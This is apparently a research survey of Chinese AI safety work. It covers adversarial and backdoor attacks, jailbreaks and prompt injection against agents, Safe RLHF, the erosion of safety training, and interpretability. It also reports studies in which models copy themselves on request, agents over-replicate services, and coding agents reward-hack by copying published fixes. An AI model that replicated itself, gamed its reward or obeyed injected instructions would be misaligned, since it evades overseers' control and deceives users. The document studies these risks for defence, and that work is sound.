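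Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and θ represents the model's adjustable parameters. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker can add any change δ up to size ε to the input and picks the one that raises the loss the most. The developer picks the θ that keeps the average loss under these attacks as low as possible.

Suppose a simple model reads one number from each road sign and outputs "speed limit" if the number is above a threshold θ and "stop" otherwise. Three stop signs have readings of 2, 4 and 6, and three speed limit signs have readings of 7, 9 and 10. The loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and an attacker can move any reading by up to 1.

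| Threshold θ | Mistakes on unaltered signs | Mistakes under the worst changes | Average worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 6.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 7.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |

Ordinary training would set the threshold at 6.5, which makes no mistakes on unaltered signs. But an attacker could then raise the stop sign at 6 to 7 and lower the speed limit sign at 7 to 6, and the model would misread both. Adversarial training would set the threshold at 5.5 or 7.5. With either one, the model misreads one sign even without an attack, but no attack can cause a second mistake. Real models often show the same trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

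Developers can't test an image model against every possible change to every pixel, so they search for a damaging change in several small steps and then adjust the model to handle it. With ten search steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as usual.

The protection works only against the kind and size of change used in training. Language models are harder to protect because text has no natural equivalent of ε. Adding just the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, even though rewording the whole sentence can preserve it. Developers train chatbots on varied examples of attacks, a defence that the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities describes as standard but flawed.

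### From image classifiers to chatbots at Tsinghua

Tsinghua became known in this field through a competition held with the 2017 NIPS conference, now called NeurIPS. Google researchers organised it and tested programs that altered images to fool classifiers against classifiers built to resist them. Tsinghua teams won all three tracks, which covered attacks meant to cause any wrong answer, attacks meant to cause a particular wrong answer, and defences.

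Dong and colleagues described the winning attack in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2018). Images they altered to fool models they could inspect often fooled other models too, including some adversarially trained ones, so a company can't rely on secrecy to protect its model.

The winning defence, by Liao and colleagues, cleaned each image before it reached the classifier. Earlier filters were designed to restore the original pixels, but the small errors they left could grow as the image passed through the classifier's layers. Liao and colleagues instead trained their filter to make the classifier's internal responses to the cleaned image match its responses to the original.

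The same group's *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong et al., 2020) tested defences at many perturbation limits (ε) instead of one. It found that the ranking of defences could change with ε, so a developer who reports results at only one value can make a defence look better than it is.

By 2023 the Tsinghua group was testing chatbots that accept images. It studied Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V with the company RealAI, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. Dong and colleagues reported in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023) that images prepared using other models made Bard describe them wrongly 22% of the time. The same approach succeeded 86% of the time against Ernie Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu.

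### BackdoorBench

Teams studying backdoors each tested their methods on their own choice of data and models, so readers couldn't tell which defence worked best. Wu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, built BackdoorBench (2022) to compare the methods under the same conditions.

BackdoorBench provides common code for eight backdoor attacks and nine defences on image classifiers. It tests every attack against every defence, and with no defence, using five proportions of poisoned training data, five model designs and four image datasets, for a total of 8,000 combinations.

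BackdoorBench reports three measures for each combination because a single measure can mislead. For example, a hypothetical model could classify 94% of normal images correctly but still give the attacker's chosen label on 99% of images with the trigger.

| | Normal images classified correctly | Triggered images on which the backdoor works | Triggered images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
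| No defence | 94% | 99% | 1% |
| Defence A | 92% | 5% | 87% |
| Defence B | 60% | 0% | 55% |

Defence B removes the backdoor completely but ruins the model. A paper that reported only the middle column would rank it above Defence A.

Wu and colleagues also found that poisoning more of the data did not always make a backdoor harder to remove. Some defences worked better against heavier poisoning, probably because the poisoned examples stood out more. A defence tested only against heavy poisoning could therefore fail against an attacker who poisons very little of the data.

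A benchmark like this needs constant updating. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists 24 papers published in 2022 and 48 published in 2024 at nine leading AI and security conferences. The Shenzhen team has added attacks and defences since the benchmark's first release.

### Tests and defences for language models and agents

Chinese work on jailbreaks often tests whether safety training carries over to unfamiliar situations. For example, a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory examined whether language models still refused harmful requests written as code instead of ordinary sentences. Other teams study agents, which can cause harm through their actions as well as their text. Researchers from Peking University and WeChat AI tried to plant backdoors in agents that shop online or use software tools, and often succeeded. A Tsinghua group studied jailbreaks of systems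 in which several agents work together.

Agents also read web pages and other material that an attacker may have written. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in that material, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. China's national cybersecurity response team warned of this risk in March 2026, after the agent OpenClaw spread rapidly in the country.

AI Safety in China lists several technical responses to OpenClaw. Tsinghua and Ant Group's security framework covers five layers of an agent's life cycle, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute released a security audit tool. Researchers from the state institute CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch.

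The 15 Chinese coding models that CAICT assessed in 2025 refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks, according to Concordia AI. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. In early 2026, CAICT tested agents that run on users' own devices. The agents seldom produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse harmful tasks, a weakness that a test of their written answers alone would miss.

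Rankings based on direct requests can also be misleading. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), Meta's Llama models looked robust when testers asked for harmful material directly, but jailbreaks succeeded several times as often as direct requests, and in some cases far more often than that. Anthropic's Claude models resisted jailbreaks much better, and for some of them jailbreaks succeeded less often than direct requests.

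A low attack success rate may offer little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, one competition produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 commercial AI systems, but developers' defences have made such attacks take much more effort. A benchmark that recorded the time or number of attempts an attack took would measure that progress better than a success rate alone.

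### Why China leads in this subject

Much of the lead simply reflects how many AI papers Chinese researchers publish. ETO's figures for 2019–2024 allow a comparison across subjects.

| Subject | Chinese articles | American articles | Chinese articles per American article |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 459,932 | 261,681 | 1.76 |
| Adversarial machine learning | 8,984 | 6,064 | 1.48 |
| AI and cyber defence | 2,852 | 2,370 | 1.20 |
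| AI and cybersecurity | 10,367 | 9,444 | 1.10 |
| AI safety | 6,772 | 11,829 | 0.57 |

Adversarial machine learning makes up 2.0% of Chinese AI articles and 2.3% of American ones. It is unclear why these shares are so close when safety as a whole makes up only a third as large a share of Chinese AI research as of American AI research.

Strength in computer vision partly explains Chinese authors' prominence in this research. ETO found that Chinese researchers focus more on vision than American researchers do, and both the Tsinghua competition entries and BackdoorBench dealt with images. Vision can't be the whole explanation if Chinese authors are also prominent in language security, as Lent and colleagues' sample suggests. That sample includes many Asian institutions but does not separate China from the rest of Asia.

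This research is also cheap. Many of the papers in Lent and colleagues' sample describe attacks on BERT and RoBERTa, older language models that a university can run on modest equipment, or on simple models that the researchers had trained themselves. Low cost lets many groups do this work, but it doesn't explain why they choose it, because interpretability research can also use small models, and CSET's earlier study of research clusters found China far behind the United States in that field.

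A background in security research is a more promising explanation. Someone trained in network security can study attacks on AI models without first taking an interest in alignment. Xidian University and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, both known for electronics and communications, are among the ten most prolific organisations in adversarial machine learning but not in AI safety. China also publishes more than the United States on AI and cybersecurity, although its lead there is smaller.

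The history of backdoor research complicates this account, because security researchers seem to have taken up the topic in large numbers only after AI researchers had. Only 3 of the 24 papers from 2022 in *SoK* appeared at security conferences, compared with 14 of the 48 from 2024. However, these figures cover all countries, and the pattern may be different for Chinese researchers.

Another possible explanation is that attack papers are quick to write and publish. A new attack that works on a standard model gives a clear result, while a defence has to withstand attacks its designers didn't think of. But American researchers have the same incentive, and their output fell. The explanation would be stronger if Chinese universities gave more weight than American ones to the number of papers researchers publish, but none of these counts measure that.

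State demand came too late to explain how the field began. CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark, which included adversarial tests, in 2024, seven years after the Tsinghua teams' victories. The benchmark may have encouraged the recent work on chatbots and agents. Infrastructure operators are also interested in the field. The State Grid Corporation of China, which runs most of the country's electricity network, has 36 articles in ETO's data.

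Vision and security together probably best explain the contrast with other safety research, but nobody has tested this directly. An analyst could do so by checking the earlier publications of researchers who wrote Chinese adversarial papers.

### The dispute over attack papers

Critics argue that attack papers add little lasting safety. A developer may fix the weakness a paper describes or replace the model, but other weaknesses remain. Meanwhile, criminals can read the paper, and they often act faster than the people who have to install a fix.

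Some of Lent and colleagues' findings support the critics. Judged by their titles and abstracts, 44 of the 80 papers mainly presented attacks, 30 presented defences and 6 presented both. The imbalance was largest for adversarial inputs, with 22 attack papers and 9 defence papers, while papers on backdoors were almost evenly divided. None of the 80 reported coordinated disclosure, in which researchers warn a developer before publishing. About half did not discuss ethics, and 36% came without usable code, which makes it harder for defenders to reproduce an attack and test a remedy.

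The age of the models partly explains the lack of disclosure, since researchers may see little point in warning Google about BERT. Lent and colleagues say, however, that BERT and RoBERTa are still widely used. They also reject secrecy as a solution, because defenders need to know about weaknesses too.

Supporters of attack papers answer that nobody can judge a defence without a strong attack. In the road sign example, a tester who moved each reading by only 0.3 would find no mistakes at a threshold of 6.5, and would wrongly conclude that the model was robust. Researchers have made similar mistakes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven relied on an effect that made the usual attacks fail without making the model robust. The paper's better attacks defeated six of the seven completely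 and the other in part.

Chinese research on text backdoors shows how work on attacks and work on defences can inform each other. In 2021 Qi and colleagues at Tsinghua proposed a defence that deletes words that look out of place, which often serve as triggers. In the same year they exposed a weakness in this defence by showing that a trigger could instead be a sentence's grammatical structure, which leaves no odd word to delete.

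This defence of attack papers is convincing when an attack exposes a flaw in a safeguard that people trust, or when it comes with a remedy, as the OpenClaw vulnerability did. It is much weaker when a paper only raises the success rate against an old model by a few points. A country's total includes both kinds of paper, so China's count of 8,984 articles is a poor measure of how much safer the research has made AI systems. It would help to sort a sample of each country's articles into attacks and defences, and to count how many of the attacks were later used by researchers to test a defence.

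## Chinese research on alignment training and interpretability

Jailbreaks exploit gaps in a chatbot's safety training, and many Chinese researchers work on the training itself.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Chatbot developers start with a pre-trained model, which has learned to predict the next word across a vast body of text. They then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps.

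1. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text.
2. The model writes several answers to each question, and people say which they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

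The reward model's scores stand for predictions about people's choices:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses A over B is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

In the last step, developers also subtract a penalty when the chatbot's wording drifts far from the original model's. Otherwise the chatbot might learn to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

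A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm, and the two can conflict. If someone asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, detailed instructions are more helpful and a refusal is safer. Two labellers who agree on both points may still prefer different answers.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University had labellers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The labellers also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violations and controversial political topics.

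The team then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm labels. A cost above zero indicates a harmful answer and a cost below zero a harmless one. Ideally no answer would ever cost more than zero, but that is hard to guarantee for everything a chatbot might write. Dai and colleagues therefore set a limit on the average:

maximise the average reward, subject to: average cost ≤ limit

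They solved this with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on harm. The chatbot trains to maximise reward minus λ times cost, and the algorithm keeps adjusting the price:

new λ = old λ × e^(α × old λ × (average cost − limit))

Here α controls how fast λ changes. In the second round of training, the limit was −3, λ started at 0.5 and α was 0.04. If the chatbot's average cost at that point was 2, which is 5 above the limit, the exponent would be 0.04 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.1, and λ would rise to 0.5 × 1.105, or about 0.55. An extra point of cost would then cancel out 0.55 points of reward instead of 0.5. λ keeps rising until the average cost falls to the limit. If the average then dropped to −5, λ would fall to about 0.53, and the chatbot could give up a little safety for more helpful answers.

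Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA. They ran three rounds of training, and before the second and third they attacked the model to find new weaknesses. Labellers judged 53.08% of the original chatbot's answers to test questions harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final version's.

A chatbot that refused every request would score even better on that measure, so the helpfulness results matter too. Human judges compared answers from different versions, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players. The final version rated 364 points above the original on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps imply that it would win about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

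Two further experiments support the design. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and safety as well as the adjustable weight did. Labellers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) separately than when they gave one overall preference (62%).

The tests covered only single questions, not longer conversations, and a limit on average cost can still allow harmful answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 answers with a cost of −5 and 10 with a cost of +10. The average of −3.5 satisfies a limit of −3, even though one answer in ten is clearly harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that change this constraint. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. Other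 papers kept the adjustable weight on cost and extended the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), for example, applied it to models that also take images.

### Why safety training can wear off

Several of the same researchers later studied how easily such training can be undone. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues argue that a model tends to return to what it learned in pre-training. The paper appeared in 2025 at ACL, a leading language-processing conference.

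The argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A good predictor can store text compactly by giving likely words short codes. A word with a predicted probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. Training a model to predict better is therefore the same as training it to compress better.

A model of limited size can't compress all its training data perfectly, and it saves the most space by fitting its largest dataset well, which is the pre-training text rather than the far smaller set of safety examples. Ji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that when a model is trained on a small amount of new data, its fit to each older dataset worsens roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If there were 10,000 times as much pre-training text as safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen about 10,000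 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training text. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The exact ratio is best read as a rough guide. The proof assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues call the main limitation of their theory.

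Their first experiment tested whether undoing alignment is easier than continuing it. They trained three Llama models on each of three datasets, including one on safety, and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss, meaning a closer fit, in all 27 comparisons.

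On the safety data, the loss was 16% to 17% lower in two of the three comparisons with Llama 3, but at most about 5% lower in the six with Llama 2. Some of the difference between the two directions may come from their different target texts, since the earlier copies may have written more predictable answers.

The second experiment is closer to what a malicious user might do. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then levelled off. The pattern was the same with positive and negative film reviews instead of safe and unsafe answers. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models, across a range of 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pre-training.

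If these results hold for larger models, a low rate of harmful answers at release is weak evidence of how a model will behave after someone retrains it. This matters most for open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. Developers could remove harmful text before pre-training so that the model learns less harmful behavior to revert to, but Ji and colleagues note that this is expensive.

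The experiments don't show how long the effects of Safe RLHF would last. Ji and colleagues trained their models on example texts instead of using a reward model and a cost model, as Safe RLHF does, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters.

### Safety training for reasoning models

Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports a similar problem, in which a model tends to become less safe when it is trained further on difficult reasoning tasks. The lab therefore trained its model on general reasoning first, then on safety, values and general tasks together. This protects the model's safety during the lab's own training, but it doesn't stop a user from removing it later.

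SafeWork-R1 starts from a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen that accepts images. After learning from worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, it goes through three stages of reinforcement learning. The first is the two-part training on reasoning and safety. The second encourages shorter reasoning, because reasoning models often write out harmful material while working towards a safe answer. The third trains the model to search for outside information and state how confident it is.

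Separate models, which the laboratory calls verifiers, score the answers. One scores safety, another values, and a third factual knowledge. The laboratory trained the knowledge verifier to give confident correct answers higher scores than correct answers that look like lucky guesses.

The laboratory uses an adjustable multiplier like the one in Safe RLHF only in the search stage, where it balances accuracy against reliable statements of confidence. In the main safety stage, it adds several rewards with fixed weights. Dai and colleagues had found that fixed weights balanced helpfulness and harm less well, though on a much smaller model.

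Shanghai AI Lab reports that its SafeWork-R1 model improved on the original Qwen model by an average of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on seven general ones. It also reports that SafeWork-R1 scored higher on safety than Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, two leading American models of the time. However, the lab developed one of the four main safety benchmarks, FLAMES, and matched the risk categories in the safety verifier's training data to those in its evaluation benchmarks. Some of the gain may therefore reflect preparation for these particular tests.

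The laboratory presents the model as an example of its "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety and capability should rise together along a diagonal on a graph. According to *R²AI* (2025), a model that stays below the diagonal risks catastrophic misalignment, while one above it may hold back innovation unnecessarily. This is a principle more than a measurable law, because the angle depends on how the axes are scaled. Stretching the safety axis to twice its length would move a model from the diagonal to above it without making the model any safer.

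### Reward hacking in agents

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the company Xiaomi, describes the problem in agents that write software. In a common exercise, an agent earns a reward if its fix for a bug in an existing program passes a set of tests. Some agents found and used the fix that the program's maintainers had already published. They passed the tests without showing that they could solve the problem themselves.

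Xiaomi noticed in early experiments that its own model tended to reward hack. It turned the cases it found into training examples and added them before reinforcement learning. It also set up the training environments to handle solutions that agents could recover from the files or find online, screened the tasks for other shortcuts, and audited the agents throughout training.

Blocking published solutions prevents only some kinds of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists others, such as writing the expected test results directly into the program or exploiting flaws in the closed environment where the agent works. It attributes much of the problem to rewards that depend only on the final result, and recommends checking the intermediate steps. Shanghai AI Lab applies similar reasoning to lucky guesses.

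Companies have a commercial reason to do this work, since an agent that copies solutions is also worse at programming. The work still fits the usual definition of alignment, but a publication count could easily miss it. ETO classifies papers by title and abstract, and Xiaomi describes its measures in one subsection of a report whose title is about scaling reinforcement learning.

Other Chinese researchers are preparing for models whose work people can't reliably judge. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarises two examples. A team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu found that people often judge a critique of a critique more accurately than the original answer, but current models struggled to criticise their own work in this way. Researchers at Alibaba had two strong models debate each other, which helped a weaker model learn to supervise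 a stronger one.

### How sparse autoencoders work

The methods above change a model's behaviour without explaining how the model produces it, which is the task of interpretability research.

At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more concepts than it has numbers by spreading each concept across many of them.

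A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to separate the concepts. Its first half, the encoder, converts the list into the strengths of many possible features, most of which should be zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original list from the few features that are active. Researchers train both halves to minimise this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖ + s × (|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |f_F|)

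Here x is the original list, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and f₁ to f_F are the strengths of the F features. The first term measures the rebuilding error. The second penalises the use of features, and researchers choose s to set the size of the penalty.

Suppose one description of a list uses a few features with a total strength of 4 and has an error of 0.5. Another uses many features with a total strength of 20 and has an error of 0.2. If s is 0.05, the losses are 0.7 and 1.2, so training favours the simpler description. If s is 0.01, the losses are 0.54 and 0.40, so training favours the more accurate one.

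The penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that are present. OpenAI researchers avoided this with Top-K, a design that keeps only the K strongest features, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone.

### Llama Scope

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024), by a team mostly at Fudan University, used a modified version of Top-K to train 256 autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B. The team trained autoencoders of two sizes at four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, with about 21 million features in total. They released all of them so that other researchers would not have to pay to train their own.

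In the layers the team compared, Top-K cut the number of active features from about 150 to 50 for each piece of text, while rebuilding the original at least as accurately. The team examined some features by hand and found no clear meaning in about 10% of them. They looked mainly at the texts that activated each feature most strongly, so the features' meanings may be less clear in other texts.

Larger autoencoders found more specific concepts. One had a feature that responded only to Brexit, while the closest feature in a smaller autoencoder responded to historical movements in general. The team trained the autoencoders on the base model, but nearly all of those they tested also worked on its chatbot version. That makes them more useful for safety research, because people talk to the chatbot version.

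He and colleagues compared their project with three large Western ones.

| Project | Model studied | Layers covered | Features per autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Scaling Monosemanticity | Claude 3 Sonnet | The middle layer | 1 million to 34 million |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | One late layer | 128,000 to 16 million |
| Google, Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | Every layer | 16,000 to 1 million |
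| Fudan, Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer | 32,000 and 128,000 |

Llama Scope most resembles Google's project in the size of the model and the number of layers covered. Anthropic's largest autoencoder had about 260 times as many features as Fudan's, and Anthropic and OpenAI studied far more capable models. But anyone can download Llama and repeat Fudan's work, whereas outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of Claude or GPT-4. Llama Scope's main contribution was a free, unusually complete set of tools, built largely on methods Western researchers had introduced.

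### Is Chinese interpretability research scarce?

In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI reported a shortage of interpretability papers, partly because it excluded papers on smaller models. In early 2024, for example, some of the Fudan researchers used a similar technique on a small model that plays the board game Othello. Concordia's rules would exclude that paper but probably include Llama Scope, since the rules covered work on the older Llama 2.

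Excluding small models can't explain the whole gap, because Toner and Acharya's earlier study did not exclude them and still found China far behind the United States in interpretability. The gap was therefore probably real at the start of the decade, and Concordia's rules made it look larger in 2024.

Later evidence suggests the gap began to narrow. Interpretability's share of Concordia's database had grown by the end of 2024, and its newsletter for early 2025 highlights three papers that use a model's internal activity for safety. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found components of image-and-text models that respond to unsafe requests, and used them to build a detector that cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to under 5%. A team mainly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Lab separated harmful from harmless internal patterns to block jailbreaks that unfold over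 several messages. A third team, from City University of Hong Kong, Harbin Institute of Technology and Microsoft, found that one main direction in a model's internal activity controls refusals, and that smaller directions control related behaviour such as role-play.

Concordia AI chose these papers as examples, so they can't show what share of Chinese safety research deals with interpretability. They also don't cover 2026. "Scarce" was accurate for frontier models in 2024 but may not describe the field today. An up-to-date comparison would also have to count papers on small models in both countries.

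### Where Chinese and Western agendas differ

The three papers from early 2025 have a more practical aim than Llama Scope or the Western projects in the table. They look for the parts of a model that matter for refusals and attacks, and two of them use the result to build a defence. The large autoencoder projects try to catalogue everything a model represents, in the hope that the catalogue will be useful later. A university can do the more targeted work with an open model and modest resources, whereas the largest catalogues came from companies studying their own systems. The difference in aims may therefore reflect money and access as much as national priorities.

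Ma Yi's group at the University of Hong Kong is trying to design a language model that is mathematically interpretable from the start, rather than interpret one after training.

Chinese alignment research differs most clearly from work elsewhere in the values that researchers want models to follow. FLAMES tests for Chinese values such as harmony as well as for ordinary harms, and researchers at Tianjin University have studied whether a model's values carry over from one language to another. The training methods are much the same. The Safe RLHF algorithm would work equally well if a developer elsewhere dropped political controversy from the 14 harm categories and collected new labels.

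## Chinese tests of dangerous capabilities and loss of control

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University reported that two freely available language models could make working copies of themselves. They said this crossed a "red line", a limit that AI systems should never pass. Seven months later Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models, including the same two, and concluded that none had crossed a red line on replication or any other risk it graded.

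The Fudan team used the term to mean the ability to self-replicate, while the Shanghai team used it to mean an outcome too harmful to accept. The experiments show that models can copy themselves when people set up the conditions for it, which is much less than escaping human control.

### The Fudan experiments

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) counted a replication as successful if a running AI system, without human help, created a separate one that worked the same way and kept running.

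The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. A program let each model run commands on a computer and prompted it to plan three steps ahead. Each model had access to its own files, including its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the scripts that start it. The researchers told each model to replicate itself but did not tell it how.

Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. With so few trials, the true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98% for Qwen and from 24% to 76% for Llama. Neither model refused. In these trials the copy ran on the same computer as the original, although the team had earlier made the process work between two computers on a local network. Among the failures, one system shut down the server running its own model, and Llama sometimes started a dummy server instead of a real one.

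The follow-up by Pan, Dai and colleagues, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), covered 32 open-weight models, with ten trials each. The copy now had to run in a separate container on the same physical server. A container is a closed-off environment that behaves much like another computer. The researchers supplied a login and the necessary hardware but left the system to find and install some missing software. A trial succeeded if the copied model and its control program were both running and answered a greeting.

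Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, although the paper gives the number as nine in places. The best two, based on Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 32B, succeeded in 70% of trials. Qwen 2.5 14B, which can run on a mid-range PC, succeeded in 30%. More capable models generally did better, with a correlation of 0.69 between success rate and score on a general benchmark. Both papers also describe successes in harder scenarios, some involving shutdown, but give no success rates for these.

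### Objections to the Fudan results

In the Fudan trials, the researchers did much of the work by supplying the files, the login and the hardware, so the task resembled installing software on a server that an administrator had already set up. In 2023 METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, described a much longer process in which an agent would earn money, buy computing power, install itself there and change its approach when a strategy failed. The Fudan trials roughly cover the installation step.

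Pan and colleagues answer that many accounts of the threat treat acquiring computers and copying onto them as separate abilities, and that users often give AI agents access to other machines for convenience. This justifies testing the copying step by itself, but "no human intervention" in their title applies only to the trial, not the preparation.

Another objection is that the trials used open-weight models. Anyone can download these, so an extra copy adds little danger. The weights of a closed model such as Claude are on its developer's protected servers, and the trials don't show that a model could get them out. Pan and colleagues chose open models because a copy of a closed one would still depend on the developer's server and would stop when the developer switched it off. They also note that the models they tested were weaker than the leading closed ones. Stronger models could therefore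 probably do the same task, but that task doesn't involve stealing protected weights.

The experiments also show little about whether a copy would survive, because apart from some simple shutdown tests, nobody tried to find or stop the copies. Outside a laboratory, a copy would use expensive hardware, and the owner would probably notice.

The Fudan team also argued that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had underestimated their own models, which had failed similar tests. The team said it had followed the companies' methods, but it used different models, different tasks and its own control program. The 2025 paper calls that program generic, while the project's website, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, calls it "optimized" to draw out as much ability as possible. The team neither asked OpenAI's o1 to copy an open model under the Fudan conditions nor gave Qwen the tasks that o1 had failed,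 either of which would have checked the argument directly.

The researchers had asked the models to replicate themselves, but press coverage made the result sound more spontaneous. The Independent titled its article *AI crosses ‘red line’ after learning to replicate itself*, although the models had not learned to do so during the study. The article did note that the first paper was still awaiting peer review.

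### Shanghai AI Lab's risk report

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the framework the lab wrote with Concordia AI. For each risk, the lab considers where people use a model, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities would make the harm possible. It then sets a red line at an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line at a scenario that could lead to it.

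These lines divide models into three zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone as usual if they keep monitoring it. They must strengthen safeguards and restrict release for a model in the yellow zone, and suspend development or deployment for one in the red zone.

| Risk | What the lab tested | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking puzzles and complete simulated attacks | All green |
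| Biological and chemical | Finding errors in laboratory protocols, hazardous knowledge, and refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure and deliberate underperformance | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal from the one set | All green |
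| Self-replication | Making a working copy on another machine | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Fraud by several agents working together | No zone assigned |

Eight of the 18 models were Chinese, and none was the lab's own. The lab also found that newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

The biological result is the hardest to interpret. A model that can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol might help an amateur complete a step they would otherwise fail. But making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill, which a written test doesn't measure. The lab said it would need a more detailed account of the threat before it could make a stronger claim. "Yellow not ruled out" therefore means the lab is uncertain, and counting it as a failed safety test would overstate the evidence.

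Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February 2026 with 13 newer models, again including eight Chinese ones. They revised five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. The new summary table describes the tests but assigns no zones, so it does not show whether any risk has moved from green to yellow.

The lab added 17 scenarios to its simulated cyberattacks, for a total of 32 environments. In a separate test, models quickly solved hacking puzzles of low and medium difficulty. They consistently failed puzzles that needed long planning or complex analysis of unfamiliar software, and seldom recovered from their own errors. These results cover only models available by the end of January 2026.

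The new edition also tests remedies, with mixed results. A training method against manipulation reduced the shift in models' opinions by up to 62%. Reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection to agents that build up their own memory and tools. In another experiment, flawed examples making up 1% to 5% of the training data made a model dishonest in unrelated areas, and cleaning the data helped only slightly.

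Concordia AI has since worked on this kind of risk management with the developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) has eight contributors, three at Z.AI and five at Concordia.

### Agents that make more copies than they need

The Fudan researchers told their systems to replicate, while Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai AI Lab tested in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* whether agents would replicate during ordinary work. The Shanghai researchers put 21 models in charge of an online service overloaded with requests and told them to restore normal service. Running more copies of the service is a normal solution, so the researchers checked whether each agent would stop at the number it needed.

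Zhang and colleagues combined the results into a risk score:

risk score = share of trials with any copying × (½ × share of trials with too many copies + ½ × scaled number of copies)

The last term converts the total number of copies into a value between 0 and 1. Each model had ten trials, and these three made copies in all of them.

| Model | Trials with too many copies | Copies in all ten trials | Risk score |
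|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 20 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 38 | 0.55 |
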